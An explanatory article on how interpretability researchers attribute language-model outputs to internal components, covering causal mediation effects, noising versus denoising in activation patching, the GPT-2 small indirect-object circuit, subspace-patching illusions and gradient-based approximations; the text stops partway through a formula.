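# Attributing neural network outputs to internal components, and when the resulting relevance claims are valid

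## What does it mean to say that a component matters for an output?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Its findings are typically claims such as "these parts cause the network to answer correctly" or "this part makes it refuse". Researchers mostly reach them by changing a part, running the network again and seeing what happens to the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) dates the wide adoption of this approach to 2020, when Vig and colleagues proposed a way to score the causal importance of individual neurons and attention heads.

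*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how a model will act in unseen situations. For purposes like these, a lot depends on what an experimenter has shown when calling a component "relevant" or "responsible". These words cover several different claims, and one can be true of a component while another is false.

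### A transformer as a causal graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model assigns "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

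The model starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that position, a running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. At the final "to", a head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from each token so far, uses the matches to set a weight for each token, and adds to the stream a transformed copy of what it reads (the "value") at the heavily weighted ones. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it passes the vector through a bank of simple units, the neurons, and adds the result back. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, whose notation follows Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,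 write the attention step in layer i as

x_i → x_i + Σ_j h_i,j(x_i)

where x_i is the residual stream and h_i,j is the j-th head in the layer. After the last layer, a normalisation step and a final matrix turn the stream at the last position into logits.

Drawn this way, the network is a causal graph. The nodes are the intermediate values, and an arrow runs from each value to whatever the network computes from it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls such graphs complete because they fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. No unmeasured factor outside the graph affects the output. The nodes between input and output are called mediators, a term borrowed from statistics.

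Researchers can choose how finely to divide the graph. A mediator can be a whole layer, a head, a neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in the space of activations (the values the parts take on a given input). Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons and heads, since a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. This is why many researchers now work with features, which are directions or learned units that they hope to interpret. They usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations using only a few active units at a time. A feature is therefore partly a product of the tool that found it. "Component" here means any internal part that an experimenter can intervene on, including all of these.

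### Experiments that medicine cannot run

Judea Pearl, whose work on causation supplies much of the field's vocabulary, gives an example of a difficulty experimenters face in other fields. A drug gives some patients a headache, the headache leads them to take aspirin, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. To measure how well the drug works without the extra aspirin, a researcher would have to treat each patient while holding their aspirin at the level they would have taken untreated. Pearl (2001) points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, crediting Robins and Greenland, that this means testing the same patients twice, treated and untreated, which is rarely feasible. Randomising patients into two groups doesn't solve the problem, so medicine has to rely on assumptions about which variables are independent of which.

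This problem doesn't arise with a network because the same network, unlike a patient, can be observed under both conditions, as often as needed. The experimenter runs one prompt and saves every activation, then runs a second prompt, replaces a single activation with its saved value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Recording is just as easy. Chris Olah notes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that researchers commonly use the responses of every neuron in a network to millions of stimuli, whereas a neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of neurons.

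Pearl's notation for setting a variable is do(M = m). The experimenter stops computing M from its inputs, writes in the value m, and recomputes everything downstream. This differs from selecting prompts on which M already equals m, because those prompts may have other things in common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The activation might cause the refusal, or some earlier layer might encode another concept that drives both. More observations of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, but overwriting the activation can.

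Full access still leaves the experimenter to decide which intervention answers the question at hand.

### Four claims behind one word

Sometimes "relevant" means that a component contributes directly to the output score. The residual stream is a sum, so a head's output stays in it as a separate term, and a researcher can measure how much that term raises the score for "Mary" relative to "John". The normalisation step makes this measurement approximate, and Wang and colleagues note that their version doesn't scale the terms properly. The definition of "direct" is also partly a convention. They count a route from a head to the logits as direct even if it passes through an MLP layer, but as indirect if it passes through another head.

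A different claim is that the component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears or weakens without it. Researchers test this by ablation, which removes the component's information, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average. They can also replace its activation with the one from a counterfactual prompt, a matched input that calls for a different answer from the original, "clean" prompt. The resulting change in output is called the noising effect. Necessity doesn't identify what information a component carries or why the model needs it, as *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) stresses.

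The claim may instead be that the component is sufficient. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The review's test is to run the counterfactual prompt, restore the component's clean value and check whether the behaviour returns. The size of the change is the denoising effect. This test doesn't quite match the definition, because the rest of the network is still running on the counterfactual prompt. A positive result therefore shows that the component is sufficient given what the other parts are doing.

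Finally, a component may carry an effect from an earlier component to a later one. This requires that the earlier component affects it and that it passes that effect on to the later one. Knowing that the component is necessary for the output doesn't establish either condition.

Saying that a component matters in any of these four senses is different from saying that it contains information. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can often read a fact from a component even when the model never uses the component for that fact.

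A circuit with two inputs is enough to distinguish the claims. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two components, A and B, that feed into a third, C, which alone connects to the output. Let C switch on only if A and B are both on, and let the output score Y be 1 when C is on and 0 otherwise. A and B are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the counterfactual prompt.

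In a circuit where C turns on only if A and B are both on, and C alone sets the output, consider a clean run with both inputs on and a counterfactual run with both off. Switching A off in the clean run drops the output from 1 to 0, so A is necessary. Switching A on in the counterfactual run changes nothing because B is still off, so A is not sufficient. A affects the output only indirectly, through C. If either input could turn C on, A would be sufficient but not necessary.

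*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyzes the same AND gate and concludes that an automated greedy search based on denoising, which discards components that show no effect, will miss the gate or recover only part of it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write x for the clean prompt and x′ for the counterfactual one. Y(x) is the output measure on x, and M(x) is the value of component M on x. Y(x, M(x′)) is then the output when the network runs on x but with M overwritten by its value from x′. The total effect of changing the prompt is

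TE = Y(x) − Y(x′)

Pearl's natural indirect effect is the part that arrives through M. Everything stays on the counterfactual prompt except M, which gets its clean value:

NIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

His natural direct effect does the opposite, giving the network the clean prompt while keeping M at its counterfactual value:

NDE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)

The controlled direct effect, Y(x, m) − Y(x′, m), is the difference in Y between X = x and X = x′ when the experimenter holds M at one chosen value m. It has no indirect counterpart, because holding variables constant cannot block the direct path from X to Y.

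It would be convenient if direct and indirect effects added up to the total. In linear systems they do. In the AND circuit, with A as the component M, the total effect is 1, the indirect effect is 0 (A on, B off) and the direct effect is 0 (A off, B on). Pearl has a patient in much the same position, who takes aspirin only if treated and whom the drug helps only when aspirin is present. The identity that always holds pairs the indirect effect with the direct effect of the *reverse* change, from x to x′:

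TE = NIE(x′ → x) − NDE(x → x′)

For the AND circuit this gives 0 − (−1) = 1, as it should.

Papers use "direct effect" and "indirect effect" in different ways. Pearl's direct effect is the effect of the prompt on the output through every route that avoids M, whereas Wang and colleagues use a head's direct effect to mean the head's own influence on the logits, avoiding other heads. The names have also changed. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the "pure" direct effect in 1992, and Pearl adopted the definition but renamed it "natural". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows a convention in which "natural indirect effect" means Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)), which is the noising effect, and Pearl's quantity is called the "pure indirect effect". The general formula in the survey by Mueller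 and colleagues also starts from a normal run and subtracts the altered one. A reported indirect effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt the network was running, which the terms "noising effect" and "denoising effect" make explicit.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-studied example in the field, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues asked how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes such sentences with the indirect object ("Mary") rather than the subject ("John"). The model is tiny by present standards and the work is old, but researchers still test methods on the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can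 be compared with earlier work.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". It does not show whether "Mary" is the model's top choice among all tokens, and the average probability of the correct name was only 49%. For counterfactual prompts, Wang and colleagues used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

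They traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. Four groups matter most here:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which signals that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They attend to the second "John" and alter the queries of the name mover heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
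- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. There are three, labelled by layer and head number: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.
- Backup name mover heads do not normally move the name to the output, but take over when the regular name movers are gone.

The other groups are induction heads and previous token heads, which help to locate the repeated name, and negative name mover heads, which make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers while tracing the circuit. In initial checks, the model could still do the task after any single MLP layer except the first was removed, but it failed when all the later ones were removed together.

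The four kinds of claim are not equivalent here, much as in the toy circuit. No components matter more for the right answer than the three name mover heads if we judge by direct contribution to the score. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so the heads look almost dispensable if we judge by necessity alone.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since measured the denoising and noising effects of all 144 heads. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but a noising effect of just 0.294. Duplicate token heads have denoising effects near zero and much larger noising effects. This makes sense for a head early in a chain, because restoring its signal achieves little while the heads after it still process three unrelated names. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but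 only one of them does by denoising effect.

Other experiments test what information a component carries. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. This supports the claim that the earlier heads supply a position and the S-inhibition heads pass it on.

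### Joining the claims

The description of the circuit combines several findings of different kinds. Some heads detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name. The claim that the name movers write the answer is about direct contribution, while the claim that the S-inhibition heads steer them is about carrying and rests on separate experiments. Mueller argues that such links need not chain, so an output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A.

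Each link can also be weaker than it looks. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that ablating a single head proves little on its own, whether or not the output changes. The experimenter also has to check what the code actually removes, use a continuous measure that is not already near its minimum or maximum, and compare the head with matched controls on data that wasn't used to select it. *Position* (2026) urges researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It uses the IOI work as an example, saying that Wang and colleagues never stated the assumption that their circuit includes all causal pathways. That seems a little harsh, since they tested for missing components and reported that the circuit failed the hardest tests. But plenty of work that cites a circuit omits such caveats.

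The same difficulty arises in safety audits, where more is at stake. Suppose an auditor argues that a feature represents an intention to deceive, that the feature drives a later component, and that this component produces the harmful answer. Even if good experiments support each of these claims, the auditor must separately show that the feature's influence reaches the answer *through* that component on the prompts the audit covers.

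## What does replacing a component's activation measure?

Each claim in the auditor's chain would rest on overwriting part of a network and checking what happens to the output. The standard experiment is activation patching, which takes a component's activation from one run and writes it into another. Two researchers can patch the same component in the same model and get opposite answers without either making a mistake, because the result depends on which run receives the activation, where the replacement comes from and how the researcher scores the output.

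### Patching in both directions

*How to use and interpret activation patching* works with a pair of factual prompts. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Let the Colosseum prompt be clean and the Louvre prompt counterfactual, and suppose the question is whether one MLP layer helps to recall the city. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the MLP layer's output.
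2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save the same output.
3. To denoise, run the counterfactual prompt again, write in the clean value and let the later layers recompute. The shift towards "Rome" is the denoising effect.
4. To noise, run the clean prompt again and write in the counterfactual value. The shift away from "Rome" is the noising effect.

Experimenters usually repeat the last two steps in a sweep over layers and token positions.

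Overwriting an activation affects only the later layers, but the saved value already reflects everything that came before it in its own run. The guide illustrates this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score for "Prize". If the counterfactual prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, since breaking any of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't restore the completion, since a random word is still in the place of "Peace". So a large denoising effect late in a network doesn't show that the late component did most of the computation.

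### Zeros, averages and other prompts

The crudest replacement is zero, which has no special meaning for most components. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt and later layers rely on it, zeroing the head removes that constant along with any information about the task, and the output may change only because the constant is missing. Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a dataset, which keeps the constant and removes only what varies between prompts. Wang and colleagues did this for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, averaging over their prompts with three unrelated names.

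Resampling replaces the component's activation with its value on another prompt. Counterfactual patching is the special case where the experimenter matches the two prompts to differ in one chosen respect, although some papers use "resample ablation" for both. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites Chan and colleagues' argument that values from real prompts are preferable because zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could actually have. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also point out that no input produces the average activation, so there is no counterfactual run to denoise.

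In their 2022 work on factual recall, Meng and colleagues avoided the need for a second prompt by adding random noise to the clean prompt's embeddings. *How to use and interpret activation patching* reports that researchers now rarely use this method. The noise sometimes fails to disrupt the model's answer, and the model can still answer correctly when the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used.

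Ablation and counterfactual patching would measure different things even if every replacement value were realistic. Zeroing the MLP layer on the Colosseum prompt tests whether the model needs the layer for anything, including reading English or recognising a statement about a place. Patching in the layer's activation from the Louvre prompt keeps those things fixed and changes the landmark.

### The prompt pair and the metric define the question

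What patching a component measures depends on how the two prompts differ. An experimenter can patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model represents the language of the sentence, or pair a Colosseum prompt ending "in the city of" with one ending "in the country of" to find where it selects which fact about the landmark to recall. Patching cannot detect anything the two prompts share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish the two politicians but miss those that establish that the answer should be a country.

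Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use this to separate two steps in answering multiple-choice questions. Some of their counterfactual prompts change the letter of the correct option and others change its content, so that one set concerns the choice of a letter and the other the choice of an answer. They denoise two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, and report

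(ℓ_patched − ℓ_counterfactual) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_counterfactual)

where ℓ is the logit of the clean answer in each run. The score is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it restores everything. This makes prompts easier to compare, but a single logit can also rise because a component raises many logits at once.

The logit difference avoids that problem because anything that raises both answers' logits equally cancels out. In denoising, though, it can make damage look like a partial recovery. The model starts out favouring the wrong answer on the counterfactual prompt, so a patch that only damages the model will lower that answer's logit. Checking each logit separately exposes this. Probabilities are harder to interpret because the effect of a logit change depends so much on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is worse still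 for exploratory work, because if ten components each contribute a little, the whole effect may be attributed to whichever one changes the model's answer.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

The two directions are not mirror images, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact expression for the gap between them. With x as the clean prompt and x′ as the counterfactual one (they write a and a′), the two measurements for a component M are

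denoising effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

noising effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

Subtracting the first from the second gives

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

INT = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′)

INT, the interaction effect, measures how much more the component's clean value contributes when the rest of the network is also on the clean prompt. The paper writes the identity as "NIE = PIE + INT", using VanderWeele's names. The "natural" indirect effect (NIE) is the noising effect, and the "pure" indirect effect (PIE) is Pearl's indirect effect.

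The simplest cases are the AND gate from the previous section and an OR gate with the same two prompts. The experimenter patches input A.

| | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y(x) | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual run, Y(x′) | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run with A switched on | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run with A switched off | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising effect of A | 0 | 1 |
| Noising effect of A | 1 | 0 |
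| Interaction effect | +1 | −1 |

A positive interaction means that the component's effect depends on the other components being in their clean state, and a negative one means that its effect is smaller when they are, as with redundant components.

The paper's claim that interaction has been present in every activation patching study seems too strong. Its own proof shows that denoising leaves out the interaction term, and Wong and colleagues use denoising. When the question is whether the intact model needs a component, noising should include interaction, because the answer depends partly on how the component works with the rest of the model.

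To find out how much the direction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by each effect and compared the two orders. They used exact patching in three sizes of GPT-2 and in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. A Spearman rank correlation of 1 means that the orders agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For GPT-2 small the correlations were:

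| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (one word changes between singular and plural) | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than (choosing a year later than the one in the prompt) | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlations for the last two tasks were even lower in larger models. GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15 on IOI with three unrelated names, and GPT-2 XL had one of 0.10 on Greater-Than.

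A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many that do almost nothing, so some of the disagreement may come from changes in order among heads that hardly matter. But some heads with large effects also change rank. In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.6 ranks second of 144 by denoising, with an effect of +1.085, and 142nd by noising, with an effect of −0.473. Denoising therefore suggests that the head is one of the most important in the circuit, while noising suggests that it is harmful. S-inhibition head 8.6 ranks 133rd by denoising and first by noising. These results are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, and individual prompts vary a lot. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its mean.

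### Distance and curvature

The size of the interaction depends on geometry. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the four runs in the formula put the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram. One corner is the stream's counterfactual value. The other three add to this value the change in the component's own output (δ_M), the change in everything that goes around the component (δ_B), or both.

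Let Ψ be the function that turns the stream at that point into the output score. If Ψ is affine (a linear function plus a constant), adding δ_M changes the score by the same amount wherever the stream starts. Noising and denoising then agree, and the interaction is zero however far apart the prompts are. If Ψ curves, the starting point matters, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

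Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope of Ψ changes. The size of INT therefore can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. Gradient-based estimates of patching depend on a similar condition, that curvature is low, because they treat Ψ as linear.

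The bound explains why close prompts give small interactions, but it doesn't guarantee that distant prompts give large ones. The evidence that they do comes from an experiment in which the team gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their counterfactual values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The relevant distance is between activations, and similar wording is only a rough guide to it. For example, Greater-Than prompts differ from their counterfactuals only in the last two digits of a year, yet the two rankings agree poorly.

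Since Ψ includes the metric, the choice of metric can create an interaction by itself. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the logit difference starts at 0, and each of two components adds 2 to it. In logits, each component's denoising and noising effects are both 2, and there is no interaction. In probabilities, the correct answer rises from 50% to 88% with one component and to 98% with both. Each component's denoising effect is then 38 points and its noising effect is 10 points, and the interaction of −28 points makes the two independent components look redundant.

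Researchers often test methods for finding circuits on models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a human-written program into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and input pair in 99 of them. Tracr gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects mostly add up. These models therefore barely test how well a method handles interactions, which are common in trained models.

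Using very similar prompts can largely avoid this issue, but it can also hide relevant components. In the IOI task, when the counterfactual prompt only swaps the names, the interaction nearly disappears and the two rankings almost match. But a name still repeats after the swap, so the experiment can't identify the components that detect repetition, and noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. When the counterfactual prompt uses three unrelated names instead, one of those heads ranks second.

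### Patching several components at once

Researchers rarely stop at single components. They usually score components one at a time and then keep or ablate a whole set. A theorem in the same paper gives the relation between the two. For components A and B,

noising effect of A and B together = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is their cross-interaction. Larger sets need a further term for every subset of two or more components. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million of these subsets, and no amount of care in measuring the heads individually will reveal their terms.

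The signs are easy to confuse. In the OR gate, switching off either input has no effect and switching off both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is +1 even though INT for each input is −1. Redundant parts have a positive cross-interaction because each has a larger effect once the other is off. In the AND gate, the cross-interaction is −1.

On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. An earlier study described the early MLP layers mainly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. A pure chain would make the cross-interaction negative, so the positive value suggests that layer 2 partly does the same job as layer 1.

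On IOI the effect is large enough that ablating more heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads in GPT-2 small with their values from prompts with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. This happens because the contribution of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact. When it is, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

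Cross-interactions can also distinguish relationships that look the same in single-head scores. Duplicate token heads and negative name mover heads both have a positive INT. The cross-interaction is negative, as in the AND gate, for all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, but positive for all eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover, because the negative name movers do less harm once the S-inhibition head is removed.

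### Activations the model never produces

Two of the four runs in the interaction formula are hybrids, combining activations that may each be realistic but that no prompt produces together. An effect measured in these runs could come from mechanisms that the model never uses in normal operation. Grant and colleagues address this problem in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2026). Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite that paper among explanations that attribute puzzling results to how researchers construct interventions.

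The problem is sharper when an experimenter patches only part of a component. A direction in activation space is a fixed combination of neurons. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter measures how far each activation extends along it (p_source and p_host) and computes

patched activation = host activation + (p_source − p_host) v

leaving everything at right angles to v unchanged.

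Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to show how patching can mislead. Given a number x, the network sets the units to x, 0 and x, then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. Only the third unit carries x to the output, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0. Patching from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what patching the third unit would give. The network looks as if it stored x along the patched direction, but the patch has only moved a difference from the disconnected first unit into the normally dormant second one.

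They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose patch has a desired effect, found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode which name comes first. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, on sentences with new names and templates. But patching the MLP layer's *entire* hidden activation increased the logit difference by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that activation can't affect the output, since the next matrix maps them to zero. After they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, patching along it reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP layer random weights, which makes it hard to believe that such a direction reflects something the model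 has learned.

The method did much better in the residual stream after layer 8. The direction it found there reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after a similar removal, and patching the whole stream gave a reduction of 123.6%. All information at a token position has to pass through the residual stream, so the signal from earlier components can't bypass the patch.

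In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, object to the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks distribute information over many neurons. Their main technical argument is that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. For example, the third unit in the three-unit network carries the signal, but when they remove the disconnected part from its direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 rather than 5, only 20% of the original effect.

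That figure depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it at the reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the output reaches 5. (In a footnote to their reply, Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the mismatch worse, but it removes the mismatch.) But the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because this network's output depends on a single combination of hidden units and both directions have the same connected part. So the test can't tell them apart in the toy network under either procedure. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels there are artificial, since rotating the axes makes the illusory direction play the faithful role. GPT-2's MLP layers have 768 outputs instead of one, so the toy result doesn't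 settle what the test shows there.

The reply is more persuasive about measurement. The MLP direction that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. If the probability of the correct name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference would fall by about 50%, but the model would still prefer the same name. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, and that three components of that strength would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall that used only one pair of facts to search for a direction. With so little data, the search may find a direction that works only for that pair.

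The two groups disagree more about what to call the results than about the results themselves. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got the intended answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They conclude that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about name position. If the question is what the model uses when it runs normally, the failure of the whole-MLP patch is probably the most informative result, because that patch writes in a value the layer really does produce. It isn't quite decisive, because the layer might contain two signals about position that cancel out, and patching along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility but find it implausible, because they expect such directions in every MLP layer between two communicating components.

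None of this matters much if the aim is only to change what the model does. In the factual recall experiment, patching along a single direction made GPT-2 XL give the wrong answer about a landmark, and the effect disappeared once the researchers removed the disconnected part. They also show that a popular way of editing facts in a model's weights is roughly equivalent to this kind of patch. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

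## When can gradients and relevance scores stand in for interventions?

Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every component on every pair of prompts. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but researchers often want to test each neuron at each token position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. At ten runs a second, patching them all would take more than eight years.

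Large searches therefore usually start from gradients. The gradient of the output score with respect to an activation gives, for each number in the activation, the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. Backpropagation, which developers use to train networks, computes these gradients for every component in a single backward pass.

### Attribution patching

Write M(a) for the output score as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the run held fixed, and δ for the change that a patch would make to a. Exact patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion splits this into

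M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), and Φ collects everything of third order and above. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed under that name in 2022, keeps only the first term. It needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, to find δ for every component, and one backward pass on the run that would receive the patch. This cost is the same for ten components or a billion.

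Suppose M(a) = a², the activation is 1 and the patch adds 2. The true effect is 3² − 1² = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding it to the first-order estimate gives exactly 8, because a² has no higher-order terms.

The estimate also depends on which run the experimenter uses to compute the gradient. Let a be 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual prompt. The noising and denoising effects are both 8, because a has no other component to interact with. But the gradient on the counterfactual run gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4, and the gradient on the clean run gives 6 × 2 = 12. Two attribution patching scores can therefore differ by a factor of three even when the effects they estimate are identical.

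False negatives are the most harmful errors in a search for components, because a component with a low score may never be examined further. One of the two common causes that Kramár and colleagues found is saturated attention. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. If the head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to the query has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even if the patched query would move the attention to another token. This matters for the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries.

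The other cause is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

The improved method, AtP\*, treats the two problems separately. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights that the patch would produce and uses the gradient only from that point on, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a test on the attention components of Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the change to queries and keys.

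### Scores that add up

An older answer to saturation is to average the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves the whole input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. For a network F, the score of input feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended this to components inside the network. The conductance of a neuron y is the part of the input's attribution that flows through it:

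Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

They illustrate it with a network that computes y = 2x and then caps the result at 1. (The paper prints "max" where the example needs "min".) With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, y is 2, so the output is capped at 1 and the gradient at that point is zero. But on the first half of the path, y is below the cap and the output rises with it, so y gets a conductance of 1. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, later showed that conductance equals the integral of the gradients along the path the hidden layer follows, which makes it much easier to compute.

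The conductance scores in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output. This property, called completeness, holds only if every route from input to output passes through the layer. In a transformer, the layer must therefore include the residual stream, since otherwise part of the effect bypasses it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Bach and colleagues devised in 2015 for image classifiers, builds the sum rule in from the start. It treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backward through the network. Component i in layer l − 1 receives

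R_i = a_i ρ_i

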